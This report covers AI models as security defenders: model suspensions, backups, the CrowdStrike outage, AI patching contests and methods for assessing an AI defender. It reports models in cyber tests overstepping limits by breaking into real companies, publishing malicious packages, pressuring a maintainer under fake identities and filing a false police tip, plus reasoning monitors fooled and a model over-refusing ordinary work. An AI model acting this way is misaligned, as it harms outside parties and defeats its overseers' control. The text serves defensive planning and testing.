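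The government ordered the suspension after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's guardrails and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. No fault or misuse by ordinary customers was involved. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company obeyed the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Most of the public detail about the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing it down.

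The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited somewhat longer.

Fable 5 behaved somewhat differently after access was restored. The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, users complained that it restricted coding tasks more and refused basic questions about biology. A SOC that had tested Fable 5 in early June would have had to repeat its tests in July.

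The suspension probably did little harm to SOCs, because Fable 5 was three days old and few can have depended on it. But the order would have cut SOCs off just as quickly from a model they had used for a year. Forlini reports that the administration also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its guardrails.

Some customers may not have known they were using the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect connections, such as a supplier's product that calls the model or a setting that automatically adopts the newest version. It also warned them against switching to another model without checking their own promises to customers and rules on handling data. These checks are hard to do well on a Friday night, so a SOC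 would want to do them for its second-choice model in advance.

### Hosted and self-run models compared

Running an open-weight model would have avoided the refusals in July and the shutdown in June, but it brings problems of its own.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the company's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The provider's guardrails may block attack material; verified access reduces this | No provider can block a request, though the model may still refuse because of its training |
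| Confidentiality | Evidence goes to the provider, which may keep it | Evidence can stay inside the company |
| Continuity | The provider or a government can end access within hours | Nobody can switch it off remotely, but it fails if the company's own machines do |
| Capability | Includes the strongest models | Often weaker, but good enough for the work at Hugging Face |
| Cost | Mostly depends on use | Hardware and skilled staff, even when the model is idle |

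A backup is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main model. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have solved the problem in June, because the order did not cover Opus, but it did not solve the problem in July, because Opus also refused much of the work. A hosted model from another company would protect against one provider's outage but might have a similar guardrail.

The intruder at Hugging Face gained administrator rights over several internal clusters, according to noze. An intruder with such rights could read the investigators' requests to a self-run model on those clusters, or shut the model down. A company's self-run backup model therefore belongs on separate machines that its ordinary administrator accounts can't reach. The company also has to protect the model's API, since thousands of Ollama servers have been left open.

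GLM-5.2 was close to the hosted models in capability when Hugging Face needed it. A Business Insider report cited by Forlini rated it on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since then, so a backup chosen in July may now be well behind. That may not matter for decoding files and reconstructing a timeline. Resistance to commands planted in the evidence may matter more. In Shah's log experiment, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 issued planted commands far more often than the Claude models did. Llama 3.3 is an older model, and the result isn't direct evidence about GLM-5.2, but a SOC should test its backup before giving it the same authority as its main model.

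Running its own model saves a company money only if it uses the model often. If a suitable server costs $10,000 a month to run and a hosted model costs $2 per investigation, the company breaks even at 5,000 investigations a month. A backup needed for a few days a year will rarely save money, so paying for it is more like buying insurance. Renting a server only when an incident starts is cheaper, but it puts evidence on another company's machines, and the team has to install the model during the attack.

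Hugging Face reduced its hardware needs by using a quantised version of GLM-5.2, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 700 billion parameters needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter but only 350 at four bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. But Hugging Face is an AI company that already has machines and specialists. One reader commenting on its disclosure doubted that smaller organisations could do the same. Another replied that four small desktop AI computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of analysis, but gave no measurements.

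Many SOCs could reasonably use a hosted model for daily work and keep a tested self-run model for emergencies. According to Anthropic, generally available hosted models can handle ordinary alert triage without special approval. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises teams to try their hosted model on real malicious material before they need it, and to keep a local model as well. Noze recommends that the incident plan name the model to use when the usual one refuses. Weekend staff also need to know how to start that model.

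## Incidents and tests in which AI acted on live systems

An AI defender that stops working leaves a company with too little protection. It can also do harm while it is working, even when no attacker has deceived it, if it can isolate computers, block accounts, install patches or send messages. The best-known accident with an automated defence did not involve a decision by an AI, but an AI defender could easily share the two features that made the accident so large.

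### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update for Falcon, its EDR software. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update changed only the settings for detecting attacks, not the program itself. According to The Hacker News (2024), the main cause of the crash was that the detection rules called for 21 inputs but Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read the last one from a part of memory that it should not have accessed.

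Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that it can monitor and stop other programs. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* confirms that the faulty read crashed the kernel, which stops the whole computer. The same mistake in a word processor would probably have closed only the word processor. Falcon also starts when the computer does, so restarting often led to another crash.

Privileged access explains why the update crashed each computer. So many crashed at once because CrowdStrike distributed the update over the cloud without first trying it on a small share of customers' machines. If it had sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and waited for them to report back, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. Security companies have a reason to send updates quickly, because a new rule protects nobody until it arrives. But even an hour's wait would have been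 enough to notice that the first machines had stopped responding.

Withdrawing the update could not repair the computers that had already crashed, since a machine that keeps restarting can't reliably download a correction. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working.

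An AI defender with permission to isolate computers has privileged access too, although it works through an API rather than in the kernel. If thousands of companies use the same model, its mistakes may affect all of them. For example, a new version of the model might misclassify a popular program's update as malware and isolate every computer that installs it.

### Patches written by AI

AI systems can also repair software, which would help defenders because the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks is shrinking. The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws.

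DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68% of those planted). They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and produced patches for 11. On average, they took 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. A company that used only one of the systems should expect to find and patch fewer flaws.

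The difficult part was deciding whether a patch worked. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a team proved that a flaw existed by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A patch had to prevent this while preserving what the program was supposed to do. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the inputs found by all the teams, not just the team that wrote it.

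Suppose a photo program crashes when a caption is longer than 64 characters, and a team demonstrates the crash with a JPEG file that has a 100-character caption. One AI-written patch shortens captions in JPEG files, which stops that crash but leaves the same error in the separate routine that reads PNG files. Another patch deletes all captions, which removes the flaw but also a feature that customers use. Both patches would pass if the team tested them only with that JPEG file and some photos without captions.

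The organisers' method would catch the first patch only if at least one team had found the PNG crash, and the second only if the tests of ordinary functions included a caption. Gong and colleagues' AI code reviewers had the same weakness. DARPA's announcement does not include the number of accepted patches that later turned out to be faulty.

The scoring rules also allowed more errors than a company could accept. A team that got half of its submissions right lost about 6% of its score on that challenge, and one that got 40% right lost 13%. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments, and a wrong patch in a competition harms nobody. On a working payment system, a patch that broke one function in ten would be worse than many of the flaws it fixed.

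After the final, DARPA paid the teams to look for flaws in important open-source software and tracked how they worked with its maintainers. The teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The AI finds a flaw and drafts a patch, which the maintainers can reject. This keeps most of the AI's speed without giving it authority to change a live system.

### Models that reached real outside systems

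In the competition, the systems worked on an isolated network. Several tests in 2026 were not isolated in this way, and the models affected organisations that were not involved in the tests.

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It described three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September. In all four, a model was supposed to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an incident that happened during a similar challenge. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some on US government websites.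 For example, models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and accessed data that required a token or a fee.

| Model and date | Intended boundary | Actual connection | Effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Simulation without internet | Internet left open by mistake | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for an outside review |
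| Claude Opus 4.7 | Simulation without internet | Internet left open by mistake | Took credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records | Anthropic's review in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulation without internet | Internet left open by mistake | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Anthropic's review in July; PyPI had removed the package after about an hour |
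| Anthropic's internal research model | Simulation without internet | Internet left open by mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Anthropic's review in July |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, July 2026 | Solve a challenge on a simulated network, using the internet to download tools | Internet opened on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project; AISI found no resulting harm | AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system |
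| Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2026 | Example tasks on web pages, with no logins, purchases or destructive submissions | Live websites | Sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic disclosed it in October, after what the police called an unacceptable delay |

Anthropic's four break-ins happened because the tests relied on a sentence in the instructions, instead of a firewall, to keep the model off the internet. The sentence told the model that it had no internet access, and nobody had checked whether this was true. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to block all outside connections by default except to the model's API, and to verify this before each test. Instructions should also say "You should not access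 the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a model that finds the second statement to be false has no rule against going online.

AISI's boundary failed differently, in that its staff had given models open internet access to download tools and had not told them to leave real people alone. One agent used several invented identities to press a project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

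The false tip came from a much more ordinary task, in which Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned several kinds of action but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. A filter classified the message as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

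Most of these actions went unnoticed for some time. At AISI, the behaviour began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search missed some runs with internet access, so the company widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four.

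### Why the models continued

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task.

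The internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It continued much less often in reruns with hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear statements about permission can therefore help, but a company can't rely on the model to notice that it has gone too far.

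Reading the model's reasoning is not a dependable check either. Anthropic tested monitors that review this reasoning afterwards and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably in tests. A SOC that supervises an AI defender should similarly compare the orders the AI sends with its permissions, whatever reasons it gives.

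### How far this applies to AI defenders

All but the milder October cases arose in tests of offensive skill. Testers told the models to attack something, ran them without the guardrails that ordinary customers get, and repeated the tests many times. Some of AISI's instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible within the rules. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, though Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

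Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The two counts cover different behaviour, and the models in many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often an AI defender would isolate the wrong server.

However, some of the conditions could occur in a SOC. An AI defender asked to find the cause of an alert may have an impossible task, because the cause lies in records it cannot search or because there was no attack. If it has broad permissions, it might keep trying increasingly drastic measures. Some defenders also use the same model under similar conditions. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 for defensive work without the guardrails built into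 Fable 5.

Newer models seem to behave better, but not well enough to be used without other limits. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would act this way on a real network.

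There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI defender harming its own organisation without an attacker's involvement. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such accidents don't happen, because a company has little reason to announce that its own software took its website offline for an hour, and staff might record the event as an ordinary outage. Perhaps few companies yet let a model isolate machines without approval, which would also keep accidents rare.

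In the closest case among the disclosures, an attacker exploited an automated defence. The security company in the Mythos 5 incident had a scanner that installed new Python packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the malicious package, which stole credentials that the model then used to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic does not say whether the scanner used AI.

### Limiting the damage

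Narrow credentials would have reduced the harm in that case. A program that opens suspicious files needs a place to run them and a way to report the result, but not a password for the company's databases. An AI defender can likewise use one credential to search logs and another to isolate computers. A separate program can hold the second credential, so that the model can only send it requests to act. Anthropic's guidance for testers follows the same principle by keeping API keys outside the environment where the model works. However, separating credentials gives staff more of them to manage, and an investigation may stall when one is missing.

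**Limits in the API that receives the model's orders** still apply when the model ignores or misinterprets its instructions. If a company tells its AI defender not to isolate the payment server, the model may lose track of that instruction or treat an emergency as an exception. If the isolation API rejects any order for that server, the order fails whatever the model's reasoning. The API should also work from a list of permitted actions, since a list of forbidden actions failed to block the false police tip. A list of permitted actions will sometimes block a useful action that nobody thought to include, but an analyst can then carry it out.

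The company also has to protect the list, because an AI defender that can edit the isolation API's settings, or change which machines count as critical, can remove its own limits.

Reversible actions are safer to automate than permanent ones. An analyst can release an isolated computer, but can't recall an email or restore a deleted file that nobody had backed up. Quarantining a suspicious file is better than deleting it, and suspending an account is better than removing it. The company can prepare to reverse a patch by keeping the previous version and practising going back to it.

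Undoing an action remotely requires a working connection, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. If an AI defender isolates the server that sends commands to end isolation, or suspends the administrators' accounts, someone may have to visit the machines to undo the mistake. Even an action reversed within ten minutes can have permanent effects, for example if it disconnects a hospital computer when staff need a patient's records.

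**A cap on the number of machines** limits the damage from errors that the other controls miss. Suppose a company has 5,000 computers and its AI defender mistakes a routine software update for malware. At the rate Microsoft's isolation API allows, 1,500 computers could be offline after 15 minutes. With a cap of 20 an hour, an analyst who notices the problem within the first hour has at most 20 to reconnect.

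The cap has to cover all the company's agents together, because ten agents with separate caps of 20 could isolate 200 computers. It also limits the defender during a real attack. If ransomware reaches 200 computers, 180 stay connected until someone raises the cap or the hour ends. A company could allow more isolations for laptops than for servers, and let an analyst approve a larger batch. The rare orders that exceed the cap would then need human approval, with its weaknesses.

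Updates to the AI defender need a similar limit. A company could give a new model version, or a new set of instructions, authority over a few dozen machines for several days before extending it to the rest. The old version would protect the other machines during that time, so a bad update could not disable every machine.

**A tested stop** lets people end the AI defender's actions quickly, and it should work without the model's cooperation. Anthropic's new control for its tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The defender should also be able to close an investigation as unresolved and hand it to an analyst. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

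Stopping the model may not stop orders it has already sent. If 300 isolation orders are waiting in a queue, the company also has to clear the queue and revoke the credential that authorised them. A drill can measure the time from pressing the stop button to the last action on any machine. The company should also run the drill outside office hours, with the staff who would be on duty then.

The stop shouldn't prevent the company from seeing what is happening during an attack. A stop that revokes only the permission to change systems would let the model keep searching logs and advising analysts. If the model can no longer be trusted, for instance because an intruder has replaced it, the company needs a second setting that disconnects the model entirely and returns its work to people and fixed rules.

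## How an organisation can assess an AI defender

Every control described so far has drawbacks. Whether an AI defender is worth having with these controls depends on the organisation's own alerts, staff and attackers, so results from another laboratory aren't enough to tell. Published guidance can help an organisation decide what to check, but the organisation has to do the measuring itself.

### Official guidance

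NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, is the guidance that fits an AI defender most closely. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Megas and colleagues propose priorities for these outcomes in three areas, called Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI). They assume that the organisation already has a security programme, which the profile supplements.

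An AI defender belongs under both Secure and Defend, because it protects the network and can itself be attacked. Defend mostly covers opportunities, such as sorting alerts, writing incident reports and locking systems down automatically, so a company that read only that part would get an overly optimistic view. Megas and colleagues discuss hostile inputs and unpredictable behaviour under Secure. They leave each organisation to judge whether the technology is mature enough for its needs, and expect it to revisit that judgement.

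NIST's project page now calls the profile the *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", although the draft keeps its old title. NIST appears to be making this change across the whole agency, since its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), also has a new name. The project page uses "SI" even for ordinary programs that generate text and images, so the new name doesn't mean that the profile covers only superhuman systems.

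The profile is also unfinished. In December 2025, NIST planned to release a fuller draft during 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May, but the project page still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists issues that participants raised in January, including governance problems, the need for consistent terms and how to keep the profile stable over time. A company can use the draft as a checklist now, but should note which version it used.

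The British government's 2024 risk assessment sorts vulnerabilities into four phases of an AI system's life (design, development, deployment and maintenance). A company that buys a finished product directly controls only the last two phases and has to ask the vendor about the others. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the assessment from the advisory firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University. The researchers collected 23 case studies, some real and some theoretical, and reported a shortage of real cases. They stopped collecting literature on 10 February 2024, before the 2025 and 2026 incidents with AI agents.

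Two newer documents focus on AI agents. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and the defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. A SOC could use it to look for kinds of attack that its own tests leave out. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits. The three US agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, but suggest that it may also suit those that deploy them. Two of the practices apply directly to a SOC: checking that the monitors work, and verifying containment before letting an agent resume.

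One definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If an AI defender isolated a healthy web server because of a prompt injection, this definition would exclude the outage, but it would include the same outage if the model had acted unprompted. A SOC should record both kinds of event separately, because an injection calls for changes on the input side, while an unprompted error calls for changes to the model or its authority.

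### How many organisations assess their AI tools

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations reported a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so only once. A single review can't catch problems introduced by a later model version, so the 40% is the more relevant figure for an AI defender.

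In the DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only 24% of that group, or about 7% of all businesses, had security practices for managing AI's risks. Another 38% of the group planned to introduce such practices within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. The World Economic Forum analysed 804 responses from 92 countries, 316 of them from chief information security officers. The British survey covered 2,112 businesses, most of them very small, chosen to represent the whole economy. The questions also differed, and a business that is only considering AI has less reason to have security practices for it. The Forum's figures better reflect an organisation with its own SOC, but they come from people with an interest in seeming careful.

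In the Forum's survey, 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cyber defence. The most commonly named obstacles were a lack of knowledge or skills (54%), the need for human oversight (41%) and uncertainty about risk (39%). In the British interviews, most organisations said they did not use AI for defence. One small business wanted an AI to hold something like an accountant's qualification before it could access the company's spreadsheets.

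Many SOCs seem to use AI without having decided what it is for. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), based on 444 responses, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* adds that the most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's tool without customising it. It also quotes SANS's finding that analysts often adopt tools individually, "without organizational structure around how they are used, validated, or governed".

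The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that the share of security and IT professionals who said they actively use AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, and that failures rose too. These surveys don't measure how good the assessments are. A company could answer "yes" after filling in a vendor's questionnaire, without testing the tool on a log entry that an attacker wrote.

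### Stating the task and measuring present performance

An assessment has to start with a task specific enough for the AI defender to fail at. "Improve security operations" is too vague. The company with the public website might write, "Investigate web-server alerts, close those that need no action, and propose isolation when there is evidence of a break-in." The defender may do one of these three jobs well and another badly.

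The company then needs to know how well it does those jobs now. It can usually count its alerts, the time analysts spend on them and the computers they isolate by mistake. The share of attacks that analysts miss is much harder to measure, because the records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. If analysts found 16 intrusions last year, the company can't tell from its records whether they missed another 4 or another 40.

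Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts is not a good way to find missed attacks, because they are too rare. If one closed alert in 1,000 hides an attack, a team that rechecks 300 of them has a 74% chance of finding nothing. It is more efficient to stage attacks. The company asks a trusted tester to carry out, say, 40 harmless imitations of real intrusions over several months and counts how many the analysts catch. The analysts should not know when these will happen, or they will be more watchful than usual.

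The comparison should also include other ways to spend the money. An AI defender that beats the present arrangement may still be a worse purchase than another analyst, better alert rules or faster patching.

### Mapping the connections and the authority

Staff who know the systems can map the three sides by answering a few questions about each.

| Side | Questions | Answers for the example company |
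|---|---|---|
| Input | What can someone without a password write that the model will later read? | Page requests, software names, emails and files sent to staff |
| Action | Which systems accept the AI defender's credentials, and for what? | The SIEM for searches, the EDR for isolation |
| Supply | What leaves the company, and what stops when the model does not answer? | Log extracts leave; investigations stop and alerts pile up |

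The answers will probably be incomplete, because data often ends up in more places than anyone intended. A simple way to check what reaches the AI defender is to send the website a request containing a harmless, unusual phrase and then search for that phrase everywhere. It might turn up in a ticket, in another AI tool's summary or in a weekly report that the AI defender reads as trusted company material.

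The company should ask vendors which models their products call and who runs them. This kind of check is uncommon. In the British survey, 15% of all businesses and 48% of large ones had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

A tester can establish the AI defender's actual authority by using its credentials to attempt forbidden actions on a spare machine. If the isolation API accepts an order to isolate a server that the defender is supposed to leave alone, the defender has authority over it.

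The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a guide in August 2026 with provisional authority levels from D0 to D5. Managers can use such levels to compare products quickly, but the company still has to write down which actions each level covers, as in the following table.

| What the AI defender can do without approval | Serious result of a wrong decision | What to test first |
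|---|---|---|
| Draft reports for analysts | An analyst believes a false report | How often analysts catch planted errors |
| Search logs and other records | Confidential data reaches the wrong place | Whether the credential opens more than the task requires |
| Close alerts | Nobody ever looks at a real attack | Misses when the evidence is hostile |
| Isolate machines on a list | A service stops until someone reconnects it | False alarms, and the time needed to undo them |
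| Delete data, install patches or change its own limits | Permanent damage, or the loss of other controls | Whether the task needs this authority at all |

An AI defender with the authority to close alerts can help an intruder go unnoticed, because an alert it wrongly closes can stay closed for good. A wrongly isolated server, by contrast, soon brings complaints. The risk of closing alerts is easy to underrate because closing one changes no computer and an analyst can reopen it.

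### Setting the limits before the tests

The organisation should decide what results it will accept before it sees any. Otherwise, a team that has spent three months connecting a product will be tempted to accept whatever miss rate it finds, even 14%. The organisation should set limits for both missed attacks and false alarms, because an AI defender can reduce one by increasing the other. The SANS Institute, in its 2026 survey of 536 practitioners, similarly recommends tracking precision and recall together instead of counting deployments.

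The example company might choose the limits below. All of the numbers are assumptions, and another company could reasonably choose very different ones.

| Measurement | Assumed limit |
|---|---|
| Staged attacks missed, ordinary evidence | 12% |
| Staged attacks missed, hostile evidence | 25% |
| Alerts passed to analysts | 300 a day |
| Healthy machines isolated during a one-month trial | 1 |
| Time to notice that the model has stopped answering | 15 minutes |
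| Time until people or a backup have taken over | 1 hour |

Small tests give only rough estimates. If the AI defender misses 2 of 25 attacks, the measured rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. That range includes the 20% that analysts might miss without any AI. With 8 misses in 100 attacks, the range narrows to between 4% and 15%, which still doesn't prove that the rate is under 12%. Even if none of 60 independent injection attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be about 5%.

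A company with 20 intrusions a year will not have 100 recent ones to test with. It can add staged attacks, share cases with similar organisations, or accept that its test will catch only large failures. In the last case, it should give the defender little authority at first and gather more evidence during use.

### Testing on past cases

An organisation can test an AI defender on its own past cases to see how it handles the company's software, naming habits and unusual but harmless routines. The tester replays the logs as they stood when the alert arrived, without the notes and conclusions analysts added later. The test set should include many harmless cases that resemble attacks, in roughly their real proportion, because these cause most false alarms.

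However, past intrusions are a poor basis for comparing the AI with people. They are in the records because somebody caught them, so the company's analysts score perfectly on them by definition. An AI defender that caught 92% of these cases would look worse than the analysts even if it also caught attacks that they always miss. A fair comparison requires staged attacks or intrusions that were discovered in some other way.

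A language model can also give different answers to the same case. Running each case five times shows whether the model caught an attack reliably or by luck. The test should cover the whole system as the company will use it, including any analyst who reads the model's reports. Testing the model alone would not show which errors analysts correct and which they accept because the report sounds convincing.

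### Testing with hostile evidence

For this test, the tester starts with attacks that the AI defender has already caught and adds text to the fields that an outsider can write. If the defender now misses one of these attacks, the text is probably the reason. Longer entries alone may confuse the model, so the tester should also add harmless text of the same length to some cases. The tester should also repeat the unaltered cases to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

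The additions should include false evidence as well as commands, such as an entry claiming that an approved test is under way. Measured success rates for hostile text have ranged from near zero to over 90%, depending on the model, the task and the wording, so a figure from a published experiment can't replace this test.

A fixed list of attack texts makes a defence look stronger than it is, so the tester should have several rounds to revise the attacks that failed. Between rounds, the tester should see only what the organisation's expected attacker would see. The tester should report both the success rate per attempt and the share of attacks that eventually got through.

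The tester also has to record what the coordinating program does with an alert when the model gives no usable answer. The tester should do all of this on a copy of the system that cannot reach real machines.

### Testing without the model

A company can test how well it copes without the model by blocking the connection to it for a few hours. The manager on duty should know about the test and be able to restore the connection at once, but the analysts should not be told. Useful measurements are how long it takes somebody to notice, how many alerts pile up, and what share of staged attacks people catch without the model.

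A result from the first month could be much too optimistic two years later if the SOC has cut staff or its analysts are out of practice.

A complete outage is the easiest failure to notice, so the company should also test partial failures, such as a model that refuses only requests containing attack code, or a service that sends some requests to a weaker model. If it relies on a verified-access programme to avoid refusals, it should test with the approved account and the real settings. When it switches to a backup model, it should briefly run the hostile-evidence test on that model, because an attacker could wait for an outage or cause one.

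### Deciding, and repeating the assessment

A company can use the results to decide which tasks to give an AI defender and what safeguards it needs. The defender may do well on ordinary cases but miss too many attacks when attackers have manipulated the evidence. The company could then let it gather evidence and draft reports but let only people close alerts. If the defender isolates too many healthy machines, requiring human approval or applying the limits on actions described earlier may be enough. If the SOC can't work without the model, the company needs a tested backup before it deploys the defender. The company should reject the product if no arrangement keeps the risks within its limits, or if the only one that does saves too little work to justify the price.

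Before giving an AI defender any authority, an organisation can run it alongside its analysts for a month, recording the defender's decisions without carrying them out. This gives a realistic count of false alarms at little risk. It is a much weaker test of how many attacks the defender misses, because there may be only one or two real intrusions in that time.

Any change of model, tool or permission can invalidate earlier test results. A new model may resist prompt injection better but refuse more malware analysis. A new tool may bring in kinds of text that the earlier tests never included, and a new permission may let the AI act on a mistake that it could previously only report. Changes outside the AI system can matter too. For example, a new website form may let strangers put text into the logs that the AI reads.

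Repeating the full assessment every time would be slow, and staff would soon avoid it if it were too burdensome. A company can instead run a small set of cases automatically after every change, and at least once a week because the provider may alter a hosted model. If those results changed unexpectedly, the company would run the longer tests. Some cases should stay hidden from the people who adjust the defender, who may otherwise gradually tune it to pass the test.

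### A worked example

The following calculation shows how an organisation could use the test results to make a decision. All the inputs are invented, with values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

- The company faces 20 intrusions a year.
- Each missed intrusion costs $200,000, and each one that the SOC catches costs nothing.
- Analysts without AI miss 20% of intrusions and never isolate a healthy machine.
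- Analysts with the AI defender miss 8% when the attacker does not try prompt injection.
- An injection hides 40% of the intrusions that the SOC would otherwise have caught.
- A quarter of intruders try an injection.
- The AI defender causes six wrongful isolations a year at $20,000 each, or $120,000. With an analyst's approval, it causes one.
- The AI defender saves exactly as much in labour as it costs to run, including the time spent on approvals.

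Without AI, the company misses 20 × 20% = 4 intrusions, which cost $800,000.

With AI, the miss rate for intruders who try an injection is 8% plus 40% of the remaining 92%, or 44.8%. Of the 15 intruders who don't try one, the company misses 15 × 8% = 1.2. Of the five who do, it misses 5 × 44.8% = 2.24. Together, these 3.44 misses cost $688,000. Wrongful isolations add $120,000, bringing the total to $808,000, slightly more than the cost without AI.

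In this example, approval cuts the cost of wrongful isolations to $20,000 and the total to $708,000, but it doesn't affect the misses.

Now suppose the model is unavailable during two of the 20 intrusions, and the company has cut its staff so much that those who remain miss half of the intrusions they handle alone. The company then misses about 3.1 of the other 18 intrusions and one of these two, which costs $819,200. Adding the $20,000 for wrongful isolations brings the total to about $839,000.

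| Arrangement (all inputs assumed) | Missed intrusions | Cost of misses | Wrongful isolations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.00 | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| AI, and nobody tries injection | 1.60 | $320,000 | $120,000 | $440,000 |
| AI, and a quarter try injection | 3.44 | $688,000 | $120,000 | $808,000 |
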